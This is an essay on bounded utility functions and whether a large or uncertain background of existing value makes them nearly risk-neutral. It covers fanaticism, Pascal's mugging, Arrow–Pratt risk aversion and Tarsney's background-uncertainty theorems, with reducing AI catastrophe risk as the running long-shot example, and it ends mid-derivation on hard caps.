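# Bounded utility against a large or uncertain background: when it is nearly linear, and what follows for AI risk reduction

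## Bounded utility, long shots and the appeal to a large background

A bounded utility function assigns higher utility to more valuable outcomes, but never more than a fixed limit. This matters in ethics because some of the largest possible benefits are also very unlikely. A donor might fund a health programme that will almost certainly save some lives, or work with a minute chance of averting a catastrophe, perhaps from advanced artificial intelligence, that would end humanity's future. If utility is unbounded, the minute chance can outweigh the near-certainty, but it seems that it need not if utility is bounded. Some philosophers answer that the limit changes little in practice. They argue that the universe already holds so much value, or that we are so unsure how much it holds, that expected utility rises almost in proportion to the value one person's choice could add.

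### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds the products to get the option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest total. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will certainly bring partial relief (utility 90). Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely (100) and the other will kill him (−100), but she cannot tell which is which. B and C each have an expected utility of 0, so she should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would do better.

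Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) distinguishes two accounts of where the numbers assigned to outcomes come from. On the first, the amount of value in an outcome is fixed before anyone considers risk, and the agent should maximise its expectation. Tarsney measures value in life equivalents (LE), where 1 LE is the value of saving one typical happy human life. An agent who ranks options by expected LE is risk-neutral, so she values a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 LE exactly as much as 1 LE for sure.

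The other answer derives utility from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The axioms require that she can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences are not circular, that very small changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference, and that replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one improves the lottery. These axioms constrain how preferences over lotteries fit together, but not how much worse it is to save 10 lives than 1,000. An agent can rank lotteries by the expectation of any function that rises with the number of lives saved, however sharply it bends, and she will satisfy every axiom and always prefer saving more lives to fewer.

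The axioms therefore permit some odd choices. As Tarsney points out, an agent who obeys them may save one life for sure rather than ten with probability 0.5. She may also prefer saving 10 lives with probability 0.51 to saving 1,000 with probability 0.5. If her utility function is convex rather than concave, she may give up saving 1,000 lives for sure for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001.

Tarsney regards this silence as a gap that some part of ethics or decision theory has to fill. The traditional way to fill it is to appeal to the long run. Over an endless series of independent gambles, an agent who maximises expected value almost certainly ends up ahead of anyone following another rule. Most philosophers reject this argument because nobody faces an endless series. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao agrees that the usual arguments for maximising expected moral value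 fail to defeat risk-averse rivals, but argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, looking at a larger series of decisions as a whole, would prefer to choose the highest expected value each time. Risk neutrality about lives thus needs its own defence, and anyone unconvinced by that defence can still adopt a bounded utility function.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Cases with enormous stakes make a bound on utility attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a future civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. He argued that even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential) by as little as 10^-20 has an expected value of 10^20 lives. His figures actually give a larger value, since 10^52 × 10^-2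 × 10^-20 is 10^30 lives. As Tarsney observes, this kind of reasoning favours the long shot even when the probability of making any difference is about 10^-30.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging shows why this troubles people. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use superhuman powers to reward you. You doubt him, so he keeps raising the reward. Unless your confidence in him falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, he will eventually name one large enough that handing over the wallet maximises expected value.

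An upper limit on utility blocks the stranger's argument. Suppose your utility runs from 0 to 1 and you give him one chance in 10^15 of being honest. No promise can then add more than 10^-15 to your expected utility, so if the wallet is worth more than that, you keep it whatever he offers. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes a variant in which he demands five dollars and threatens to simulate an immense number of suffering people unless he gets it. Resisting this threat also requires a lower limit on utility.

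There are arguments for giving up unbounded utility besides the fact that doing so avoids one awkward case. The same post restates a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone can offer an agent with unbounded utility an infinite series of bets, each with a positive expected utility, such that she is certain to lose if she takes them all. McGee conceded that no one can place infinitely many bets, but replied that it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys other arguments, which rely on gambles that a fanatic must prefer to every possible outcome of the gamble. Someone with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid learning how a gamble came out.

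One argument against bounded utility appeals to what is good for each person. Suppose there are *n* people and two options. The first gives a benefit to one person picked at random. The second is a gamble with a 1 in *n* chance of giving all *n* people a slightly larger benefit, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and gets more under the gamble, so each has reason to prefer it. Yet if *n* is large enough, an agent whose utility is a bounded function of total benefit will choose the single sure benefit. The argument shows that bounding total value can conflict with the interests of everyone affected, but it does not by itself establish fanaticism in full strength. Someone who cares about average welfare, with a limit on how well any one life can go, can accept the gamble without becoming a fanatic. Another objection to bounded utility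 is that saving a third person's life should not count for less because the agent has already saved two.

The main alternative to bounding utility is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks that a person ignores one at a time can add up to a large one.

### The running case

In Tarsney's example, an agent can either save 100 lives for certain (the sure thing) or lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a billion (10^-9), with 10^52 future lives at stake (the long shot). In Tarsney's simplified model, the long shot yields 10^52 LE with probability 10^-9 and nothing otherwise.

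A risk-neutral agent would choose the long shot, because its expected value is 10^43 LE, 10^41 times that of the sure thing.

Now suppose the agent has a bounded utility function. A convenient one is u(x) = x / (x + k), where x is the amount of value and k, the scale, is the amount over which the function bends noticeably. Utility is 0 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = k and 0.99 at x = 99k, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Assume for now that the world contains no other value, so x is only what the agent's choice produces.

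| Scale k (LE) | Expected utility of 100 lives for sure | Expected utility of the long shot | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | about 10^-6 | about 10^-9 | sure thing, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 10^10 | about 10^-8 | about 10^-9 | sure thing, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^11 | about 10^-9 | about 10^-9 | nearly a tie |
| 10^14 | about 10^-12 | about 10^-9 | long shot, by a factor of 1,000 |

The long shot scores the same in every row because 10^52 lives provide practically all the utility possible. With k at 10^10, the prize already brings the agent within about 10^-42 of the limit, so a prize a billion times larger would add almost nothing. The choice therefore depends on whether the prize's probability, 10^-9, is greater than the utility of 100 lives, roughly 100/k. The sure thing wins if k is below about 10^11 LE.

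That number shows roughly how tight the bound has to be. By the estimate Tarsney cites, roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. To prefer the sure thing here, the agent's utility function must already curve noticeably at stakes comparable to every human life so far, and this leads to strange preferences in other cases. With k at 10^10, she would rather have some probability p of saving 10^12 lives than a probability of 0.99p of saving any larger number. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a limit low enough to affect real choices looks like indifference to how many people are involved, while a limit far above that number makes no practical difference.

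### The appeal to a large background

These calculations all count value from zero. An agent who cares about the total value in the world cannot do that, because most of that value does not depend on her. Tarsney compares her to a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings. The saver cares about her net worth when she retires, which is the value of the fund plus the value of everything else she will own. The background value is the moral counterpart of those other assets. It is the part of total value that stays the same whichever option the agent takes.

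The background is plausibly enormous. Earth has had life for roughly four billion years. Tarsney and Thomas note in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, at any time in its recent history, Earth has been home to billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates, and quintillions of insects and other animals. The observable universe contains hundreds of billions of galaxies and is probably a small fraction of the whole universe.

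The informal argument is that total value is vast and one agent's effect on it is small, so her options differ only over a short stretch of her utility curve. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, and on a straight line expected utility and expected value rank options identically. On this argument, the bounded agent should choose as the risk-neutral agent does and take the long shot. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a nearly best possible future, makes a version of this argument. If the universe is as big as leading cosmological theories suggest, it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so Earth's civilisation makes only a tiny difference to the total, and "strictly concave functions are approximately linear for small changes". A strictly concave function is one whose slope keeps falling.

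High up a bounded curve the slope is close to zero, but this doesn't change how the agent ranks the options, because it shrinks the utility of both by the same factor. The ranking can change only if the slope varies across the range of outcomes at stake. For the curve to be straight over that range, it must be straight across the long shot's whole prize of 10^52 LE, even though the probability of winning it is tiny. This is why Forethought compares the universe with Earth's entire future and not with the effect of a single donation.

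The argument also works only against views that limit the value of the world as a whole. Someone could instead limit the value of the difference that she, or humanity, makes. The background would then not affect her calculation, and the table above would still hold. Forethought sees serious problems with such views. For example, they can favour one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some.

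The appeal to the background comes in two forms, which people often confuse. In one, the agent knows how large the background is, so she is at a definite point far along her utility curve. The appeal then works only if the slope of the curve hardly changes between that point and a point 10^52 LE further on. A large background does not guarantee this. For some bounded functions, the slope falls by the same proportion over every stretch of a given length, however far out the agent is, so a known background makes no difference.

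In the other form, she does not know how large the background is. She cannot tell whether her 100 lives would fall on a steep or a flat part of the curve, so she has to average over all the points where she might be, which smooths out the bends. The main condition is that her probabilities must be spread widely enough and must not fall too fast at the extremes. Her utility function can then have almost any increasing shape, even one with a sudden jump. Tarsney's theorems, which belong to this form, show that enough background uncertainty can make a long shot the better choice on every increasing utility function, bounded or not.

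An agent can meet one condition and fail the other. If she is certain that the background is 10^60 LE, the averaging argument doesn't apply, and how closely she matches the risk-neutral agent depends on the shape of her utility function. If her distribution over the background is centered on zero, she can't appeal to a large total, but a wide enough spread may still lead her to choose as the risk-neutral agent would. Tarsney notes that shifting the whole distribution up or down doesn't change his results.

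## When a known background makes a bounded function nearly straight

Suppose the agent knows that the background value is exactly b. In the 1960s, economists studying choices about money developed a way to measure how much a utility function bends around such a starting point.

### The correction for bending

For a gain of d LE on top of a background of b, Taylor's formula, a standard way to approximate a smooth function near a point, gives

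u(b + d) − u(b) ≈ u'(b)d + ½u''(b)d²

Here u'(b) is the slope of the utility function at b, and u''(b) is the rate at which the slope changes there. The first term is what the gain would be worth if the curve carried on as a straight line. The second term corrects for bending, and it is negative wherever the slope is falling. Dividing the second term by the first gives the correction as a fraction of the straight-line value:

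½ · (u''(b) / u'(b)) · d = −½ r(b) d, where r(b) = −u''(b) / u'(b)

The straight line therefore overstates the gain in utility by a fraction of about r(b)d/2. If r(b) is 10^-10 per LE, the error is about 0.005 per cent for a gain of a million LE and 5 per cent for a gain of a billion.

Here r is the agent's absolute risk aversion, or Arrow–Pratt measure. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Arrow (1965), in *Aspects of the theory of risk-bearing*, each proposed it as a measure of how much an agent with a given wealth dislikes risk. According to Yaari, in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*, Arrow lectured on it in Helsinki in 1963, and he and Pratt worked in parallel and independently. Both wrote about money, but the algebra requires only an increasing function of some quantity, so it also applies to moral value.

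Pratt arrived at r by asking how much an agent would pay to avoid a gamble with an average payoff of zero. This amount, the risk premium, leaves the agent indifferent between paying it and facing the gamble. *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), a summary of his article, shows by expanding both sides with Taylor's formula that, for small gambles, the premium is about half the gamble's variance times r(b). Two agents with the same r at b will therefore pay nearly the same to avoid a small gamble, even if their utility functions otherwise differ.

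The informal argument for a large background resembles a classical result about small gambles. As *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) puts it, anyone who maximises expected utility will choose almost as a risk-neutral agent would from a menu of sufficiently small gambles. In that result, the starting point is fixed while the gambles shrink towards zero. The appeal to a large background instead fixes the gamble and moves the starting point outwards. The background affects the error term only through r(b), so a bigger universe brings the agent closer to risk neutrality only if r falls as b grows.

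Taylor's formula also breaks down when r(b)d is not small. With r at 10^-10 and a gain of 10^12 LE, its correction is 50 times the straight-line value, which would give the gain a negative value. An exact version tracks the slope u' itself. In *Monotone Risk Aversion*, Nielsen (1997) uses the term "cumulative absolute risk aversion" for minus the logarithm of u', which rises at the rate r. If it rises by A between b and b + d, the slope at b + d equals the slope at b multiplied by e^−A. If the curve is concave and r never exceeds ε over that interval, then A is at most εd. The straight line then overstates the gain by at most ½εd of the straight-line value, whatever the size of the gain.

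### Three bounded functions

Three utility functions show how differently agents with bounded utility can respond to the same background. All three start at 0 when total value is 0, approach 1 without reaching it, and have the same scale, k.

The hyperbolic function, x/(x + k), which was used in the earlier example of the 100 lives and the long shot, has an absolute risk aversion of 2/(x + k), which falls towards zero as x grows. The exponential function, 1 − exp(−x/k), has a constant absolute risk aversion of 1/k. The Gaussian function, 1 − exp(−(x/k)²), has an absolute risk aversion of 2x/k² − 1/x, which rises without limit as x grows.

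If k and the background are both 10^10 LE, all three formulas give the same absolute risk aversion, 10^-10. Each agent would then give up about 50 LE to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a million LE, and their small choices would be indistinguishable. If the background is 10^12 LE and k is unchanged, the hyperbolic agent would give up about 1 LE to avoid the same gamble, the exponential agent still about 50, and the Gaussian agent about 10,000.

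The differences are larger when the stakes are astronomical. To a risk-neutral agent, a gain of 10^12 LE is worth 10^11 times as much as a gain of 10 LE. The table gives this ratio for each bounded agent as a fraction of 10^11, so an entry of 1 would match the risk-neutral ratio.

| Background b (LE) | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-3 |
| 10^12 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-5 |
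| 10^15 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-8 |

In the hyperbolic column, the fraction is exactly (b + k + s)/(b + k + a), where a is the large gain and s is the small one. It approaches 1 as the background grows, but it is close to 1 only when the background is large compared with the prize, not just with the scale of the function. At 10^12 LE the background is 100 times k, but the agent still counts the prize at only half its risk-neutral value because the prize is as big as the background. For the fraction to reach 0.99, the background has to be about 100 times the prize, or about 10^54 LE for a prize of 10^52 lives.

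Adding a background b to every outcome multiplies every gain in the exponential agent's utility by exp(−b/k), which leaves its ranking of options unchanged. Pratt showed that an agent has constant absolute risk aversion exactly when shifting its starting point leaves its preferences unchanged. Apart from the straight line, only exponential curves have this property, and the increasing ones have an upper limit only if they bend downwards.

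A larger background moves the Gaussian agent further from risk neutrality. When b is 10^15 LE, a gain of a trillion LE is worth only 5,000 times as much to her as a gain of ten LE.

These fractions determine how each agent chooses between saving 10 lives for certain and some chance of saving 10^12. A risk-neutral agent takes the chance if its probability is above 10^-11. With a background of 10^15 LE, the hyperbolic agent's threshold is almost the same. The exponential agent requires a probability above 10^-9, as she would with any other background. The Gaussian agent requires more than 2 × 10^-4, so she would save ten people for certain rather than take a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a trillion.

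An agent whose utility curve bends a good deal can still make the risk-neutral choice in a particular case if the long shot has a wide enough margin in expected value. If the trillion lives came with a probability of one in a million, the hyperbolic and exponential agents would both choose them at every background in the table. A nearly straight curve guarantees that the agent's ranking matches the risk-neutral one when the margin is thin.

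### What has to happen to the slope

The three cases suggest a general test for any increasing, bounded utility function whose slope falls steadily from some point on. A large known background b makes the function nearly straight over a gain of d if u'(b + d)/u'(b), the slope after the gain divided by the slope before it, tends to 1 as b grows. The slope anywhere between b and b + d lies between the slopes at the two ends, so if those are nearly equal, the function is nearly straight over the whole stretch. The condition is also necessary for the agent to approach risk neutrality for gains of every size.

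As b grows, the slope ratio for the hyperbolic function, ((b + k)/(b + k + d))², tends to 1. For the exponential it is exp(−d/k) at every b, and for the Gaussian it tends to 0. For the ratio to tend to 1, the integral of absolute risk aversion over an interval of fixed length d must tend to 0 as b grows.

Absolute risk aversion has to approach zero as the background grows; a steady fall is not enough. For example, the average of the two exponential functions 1 − exp(−x/k) and 1 − exp(−2x/k) has an absolute risk aversion that falls steadily from about 1.67/k at x = 0 but never drops below 1/k. A larger background therefore makes an agent with this utility function somewhat less cautious, but only up to a point.

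The absolute risk aversion r(x) of a bounded function also can't fall arbitrarily fast. Relative risk aversion is x times r(x), and it measures an agent's dislike of gambles whose stakes are percentages of what she has. In *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, Suen (2009) proves that a smooth concave function has an upper limit if its relative risk aversion settles at a value above 1, and has none if its relative risk aversion stays at or below 1 from some point on. A corollary in the paper wrongly counts every function whose relative risk aversion tends to exactly 1 as unbounded. For large x, the function 1 − 1/ln x never exceeds 1, although its relative risk aversion, 1 + 2/ln x, falls towards 1. The error makes no practical difference here, because if the relative risk aversion of a bounded function settles anywhere, it settles at 1 or higher. At large b the absolute risk aversion is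 therefore at least about 1/b, and the straight line overstates the value of a gain of d by a fraction of at least roughly d/2b. Even with the most favourable bounded curve of this kind, an agent who wants to be within 1 per cent of risk neutrality needs a background at least 50 times the size of the gain.

Besides a concave curve and a tiny d/b, Forethought's version of the argument assumes that relative risk aversion stays moderate as total value grows. The approximate error, ½r(b)d, equals half the relative risk aversion at b times d/b, so a tiny d/b makes the error tiny only if this assumption holds. It holds for the hyperbolic function, whose relative risk aversion rises towards 2 but never reaches it. For the exponential function, relative risk aversion is b/k, which grows exactly as fast as d/b shrinks, so the error does not shrink and the argument fails.

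Economics gives limited support for thinking that a reasonable bounded function has the shape Forethought needs. Arrow conjectured that people's absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer while their relative risk aversion rises, and the hyperbolic function fits both halves. Yaari reports that both halves gave sensible predictions about how behaviour changes with wealth. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) proposes several utility functions that are bounded above and below, a property it ties closely to rising relative risk aversion. But the evidence about money comes from comparing richer people with poorer ones or observing people as their wealth changes. There is no comparable evidence for moral utility functions, because nobody has observed an agent making moral choices in worlds that differ by a factor of a thousand in total value. Even if Arrow's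 conjecture held for moral utility, it would leave open whether absolute risk aversion falls to zero or levels off above it.

A better reason comes from how these agents treat losses. With k at 10^10 LE and a background of at least 10^12, the exponential agent regards the loss of 10^12 LE as about 10^43 times worse than the best possible gain is good. She would refuse unlimited benefits for everyone if they came with one chance in 10^43 of losing a trillion of the lives already there. Her bound stops her from chasing tiny chances of enormous gains, but she still gives extreme weight to tiny chances of enormous losses. The Gaussian agent weighs such losses even more heavily. With a background of 10^15 LE, the hyperbolic agent treats a loss of 10^12 as only 0.1 per cent worse than a risk-neutral agent would. Anyone who adopted a bounded function to escape fanaticism therefore has good reason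 to prefer a curve like the hyperbolic one, and on that curve a large enough known background makes her choices nearly risk-neutral again.

But some people think that value the agent can't affect should make no difference to what she chooses. If she accepts this and wants a smooth utility function with an upper limit, Pratt's result implies that the function must be exponential. No known background, however large, can then make her switch to the long shot.

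### Being near the limit

With a background of 10^15 LE, the hyperbolic agent's utility is about 0.99999, out of a possible 1. Saving ten people adds about 10^-19 to it, and saving a trillion adds about 10^-8. The small size of these gains does not mean she has stopped caring about either.

A low slope shrinks both gains by the same factor, so the trillion lives still add about 10^11 times as much as the ten. Yaari points out that multiplying every utility by the same number changes u'' but not the measures of risk aversion, which is one reason to use those measures instead. The agent will still take any improvement that requires no sacrifice, however little utility it adds, and she will still give up a smaller improvement for a larger one.

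Rounding can make the gains look like zero. A computer working to the usual sixteen or so significant digits will calculate that saving ten people adds nothing to the hyperbolic agent's utility at this background, because the gain of 10^-19 is rounded away when added to 0.99999. The same happens to the exponential agent's gains, which are about exp(−100,000) times as large as they would be with no background. The ratios in the table still hold, but anyone checking them has to cancel the common factor first.

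How near she is to the ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how she chooses. A more useful quantity is the utility she has left to gain divided by the current slope. This is the amount of value that would take her to the ceiling if the curve continued in a straight line, so it limits how much any prize can count for, measured at the rate she applies to small gains. For the hyperbolic agent it is b + k, which grows with the background because the slope falls faster than the remaining utility, so larger and larger prizes count almost in full. For the exponential agent it is always k, so no prize can count for more than 10^10 LE. For the Gaussian agent it is k²/2b, so with a background of 10^15 LE, even the best possible future is worth no more to her than 50,000 lives at the rate she applies to small gains.

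### A hard cap, and aims that do not saturate

Everything so far assumes that more value always adds some utility. An agent's utility might instead rise in a straight line with total value up to a hard cap at, say, 10^14 LE, and stay constant after that. A larger background can then make her less risk-neutral. With a background of 10^10 LE, she is exactly risk-neutral about gains of 10 and 10^12 LE, since neither takes her to the cap. With a background 5 LE short of the cap, both gains take her to it, so they add the same utility. With a background of 10^15 LE, her utility curve is still straight over the relevant range, but it is flat. Neither gain adds anything, the slope ratio is zero divided by zero, and she is indifferent between saving a trillion people, saving ten and saving none.

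She is indifferent to losses as well as gains. She could lose 9 × 10^14 LE, about 9,000 times as many lives as there have ever been people, without her utility changing. That is a strong reason to reject hard caps and require a utility function that always increases. Someone who keeps the cap could add a rule that ties go to the option with more expected value. She would then be perfectly risk-neutral past the cap, but only because of the rule. If an agent is unsure whether the background has passed the cap, the possibilities in which it has not can break the tie.

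The other exception can arise without an unusual curve. Real agents also care about their own comfort, their families and their projects, and these aims may matter just as much to them when the background is larger. Suppose that the hyperbolic agent's utility is u(total value) plus a separate term for her own comfort, which does not depend on the background. With a background of 10^10 LE, suppose she is barely willing to give up a holiday to save ten lives. The holiday is then worth about 2.5 × 10^-10 units of utility to her. If the background is 10^15 LE, saving ten lives adds only 10^-19 units, and she will keep her holiday unless giving it up would save about 25 billion people.

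As the background grows, her ranking of charities approaches the risk-neutral one, but her reasons to give to any of them fade away. Only ratios of gains matter, as before, but whether she gives at all depends on the ratio between a moral gain, which shrinks with the background, and a personal one, which does not. She can avoid this by counting her own comfort as part of total value, so that both gains shrink by the same factor. She could also hold that morality sets how much she should give up and that the utility function only ranks the ways of spending it. Without one of these moves, the appeal to the background supports giving nothing as well as supporting the long shot. The same problem arises for anyone who gives a fixed weight to a moral aim outside total value, such as keeping promises.

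### Lower limits and convex stretches

The cautious behaviour so far comes from concave stretches, where the slope is falling. Where the slope is rising, r is negative and the agent overrates large gains. The Gaussian function has such a stretch between 0 and about 7 × 10^9 LE when k is 10^10. With no background, the Gaussian agent values a gain of 10^12 LE, relative to a gain of 10 LE, ten million times as highly as a risk-neutral agent would.

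In economics, a utility function doesn't need a convex stretch of this sort. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed one in 1948 to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, but Yaari recounts that Arrow disliked the idea and suspected instead that gamblers exaggerate small probabilities. The functions that Arrow and Priebsch propose are for consumption, which can't go below zero, and a function that starts at zero can have lower and upper limits and still be concave throughout. Total moral value can be negative, since a world may contain more suffering than happiness, and there may be no limit to how bad it can get. If there is no such limit, a function that increases over the whole range and is bounded below must be convex somewhere.

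A symmetric version of the hyperbolic function, x/(|x| + k), runs from −1 to 1 and is convex for all negative totals. A large negative background still makes it nearly straight. With b at −10^15 LE, the agent values a gain of 10^12, relative to a gain of 10, at 1.001 times what a risk-neutral agent would. With b at −10^12 the figure is 101, because the gain would bring the total back to zero, and the curve steepens sharply as it approaches zero. An agent who believes she lives in a bad world of moderate size therefore favors long shots more than a risk-neutral agent does.

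Forethought regards this eagerness as a reason to reject any meaningful lower limit. Suppose a world's total is −100k, so that the symmetric function gives it a utility of about −0.99. The agent is offered a gamble with equal chances of making up for all the existing suffering, which would bring the total to zero, and of adding any further amount of suffering, however vast. Her utility can't fall below −1, so the gamble is worth at least −0.5, and she accepts. The function's near-linearity doesn't prevent this choice, because the stakes are at least as large as the background.

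## How uncertainty about the background straightens the function

An agent who does not know the background does not know where she is on her utility curve, so she has to average the slope over the possibilities. How close this brings her to risk neutrality depends on the shape of her probability distribution over the background.

### The effective utility function

Let B be the uncertain background and g its probability density. Assume that B is independent of what the agent chooses and of how her choice turns out. The expected utility of adding x LE is then

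v(x) = E[u(x + B)] = ∫ u(x + b) g(b) db

The function v is her effective utility function. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of v over the gamble's possible payoffs, so an agent with the function u and an uncertain background ranks options exactly as an agent with the function v and no background would. The Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion therefore applies to v, and her aversion to risk depends on how much v can curve.

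Averaging over the background smooths u. Each value of v is a weighted average of the values of u on either side, and the density g determines how wide a range the average covers and how quickly the weights fall towards its edges.

Suppose an agent cares only whether total value reaches 10^15 LE, so her utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If she knows that the background is 5 LE short, saving ten people and saving a trillion are equally good. Now suppose she is unsure of the background and represents it with a Laplace distribution centred at 10^15 LE with a scale of 10^14 LE. A Laplace density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, and its scale is the distance over which it falls by a factor of e, about 2.7.

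Saving ten people now makes a difference only if the background is at most ten LE short of 10^15, which has a probability of about 5 × 10^-14. Saving a trillion makes a difference if the background is at most a trillion LE short, which has a probability of about 0.005. Saving the trillion therefore adds 0.995 × 10^11 times as much expected utility as saving the ten, compared with 10^11 times for a risk-neutral agent. The ratios are close because the trillion-LE interval is 10^11 times as wide as the ten-LE interval, and the probability density hardly changes across either.

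### The decay-rate inequality

Any increasing function is a stack of steps like this one, perhaps infinitely many and infinitely small, and the same reasoning applies to each. To get a general limit on how much v can bend, write the average over total value, y = x + b, instead of over the background:

v(x) = ∫ u(y) g(y − x) dy

Raising x now slides the density along and leaves u where it is. The slope of v is

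v'(x) = ∫ u'(y) g(y − x) dy

Each stretch over which u rises contributes in proportion to the size of the rise and to the probability density there. At a jump, the height of the jump takes the place of u'(y)dy. Differentiating again affects only g:

v''(x) = −∫ u'(y) g'(y − x) dy

The decay rate of the background, ρ, is the largest value of |g'|/g, or the fastest proportional change in the density per LE. Tarsney says that a background has "large tails" if this rate is finite. By definition |g'| is never more than ρg. Since u is increasing, u' is never negative, and so

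|v''(x)| ≤ ∫ u'(y) |g'(y − x)| dy ≤ ρ ∫ u'(y) g(y − x) dy = ρ v'(x)

Dividing by v'(x) gives |v''|/v' ≤ ρ. The proof requires only that u has a finite average and never falls. If u fell in places, positive and negative contributions to v' could cancel and leave a tiny slope that changed very quickly.

The absolute risk aversion of v therefore never exceeds ρ, whatever the scale k of the original function. Over a payoff range R, the slope of v can change by at most a factor of e^(ρR), so v is nearly straight whenever ρR is small. With a Laplace background of scale 10^15 LE, ρ is 10^-15. Suppose an agent with this background must choose between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving a trillion. If her utility function is increasing and her expected utilities are finite, the lowest probability at which she takes the gamble is within about 0.05 per cent of the risk-neutral 10^-11.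 This holds even if her utility function has only two values.

For a prize of 10^52 LE to count for at least 99 per cent of its risk-neutral value on every increasing utility function, the scale of the Laplace background has to be far larger, about 5 × 10^53 LE.

The inequality limits both excessive caution and excessive eagerness for long shots, which come from different parts of the density. Where g rises with b, as it does in the left tail, it tends to make v concave and the agent cautious, and where g falls, it tends to make v convex and the agent eager for long shots. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021), an economics paper about gambles for money, defines the "exponential size" of a background as 1 divided by the largest value of g'/g. The exponential size depends on how fast the density rises but not on how fast it falls, so it limits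 only caution. The paper's two-sided version is exactly 1/ρ.

No smaller limit would work for every increasing function. For a utility function with a single step at total value c, the slope v'(x) is proportional to g(c − x), so the absolute risk aversion of v is g'/g at the point c − x. Placing the step where the density changes fastest proportionally makes the inequality an equality. Mu and colleagues use this connection in their proof, treating the background's cumulative distribution as a hypothetical agent's utility function and comparing her risk aversion with that of an agent with exponential utility.

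### Laplace, Cauchy and normal backgrounds

For a Laplace density with scale λ, |g'|/g equals 1/λ everywhere except at the peak, where the density has a corner. The decay rate is therefore 1/λ.

The Cauchy density centred at zero is proportional to 1/(1 + (b/λ)²), and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. For this density, |g'|/g is 2|b|/(λ² + b²). This is zero at the centre, rises to a maximum of 1/λ at a distance λ from the centre, and then falls back towards zero, so the decay rate is again 1/λ.

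For a normal density with standard deviation σ, |g'|/g is the distance from the mean divided by σ². This ratio grows without limit, so the decay rate is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound.

For example, suppose the agent's utility is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some total well below the centre of her distribution, so she is probably past the step already. The Laplace and Cauchy scales and the normal standard deviation are all 10^14 LE. The table gives the ratio of the value she places on saving a trillion people to the value she places on saving ten, as a fraction of the risk-neutral ratio.

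| Distance of the step below the centre (LE) | Laplace | Cauchy | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 10^16 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0.63 |
| 10^18 | 0.995 | 0.999999 | 0.01 |

The agent's choice matters only if the background falls short of the step, so what matters is how large the shortfall is likely to be when there is one. With a Laplace background, the average shortfall is 10^14 LE, a hundred times the larger payoff, however remote the step. With a Cauchy background, the typical shortfall grows as the step gets farther away, while with a normal background it shrinks. If the step is 10^18 LE below the mean, a normal background that falls short will almost certainly do so by only about 10^10 LE, so saving 10^12 people is hardly better than saving a few times 10^10.

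In that last case the probability of falling short at all is about e^(−50,000,000), so the example requires a utility function that is perfectly flat everywhere else. If u also rises near the centre of the distribution, that rise usually outweighs the distant step. For example, let u be the symmetric hyperbolic function x/(|x| + k) with k at 10^10 LE, and let the background be normal with a mean of 10^15 and a standard deviation of 10^14. The steep part near zero contributes less than 10^-15 of the slope of v. The agent behaves almost exactly as she would if she knew the background was 10^15, which for this function means nearly risk-neutrally. A normal background can therefore straighten many functions, but not all of them.

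Widening the distribution helps in every case. Tarsney points out that stretching a density sideways by a factor m divides its height by m and its slope by m², and therefore its decay rate by m. He also compares the spread of the background with the range of payoffs. If the background's interquartile range, the width of its middle 50 per cent, is ten times the payoff range, the density can change across that range by a factor of at most about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and 1.22 for a Cauchy, and the slope of v can change by no more than that.

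A wide distribution with sharp edges or isolated spikes does not have a finite decay rate. If an agent is certain that the background lies between two limits, and her utility function rises only outside them, her uncertainty does not smooth the rise. Tarsney notes, though, that a finite rate is not strictly necessary, since a spike at one point may have little effect on the overall result.

### A hard cap under uncertainty

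Uncertainty restores the concern that an agent with a hard cap, u(x) = min(x, C), loses when she knows that the background is well past the cap. Each extra LE adds one unit of utility if the total is below the cap and nothing if it is above, so

v'(x) = probability that B is below C − x

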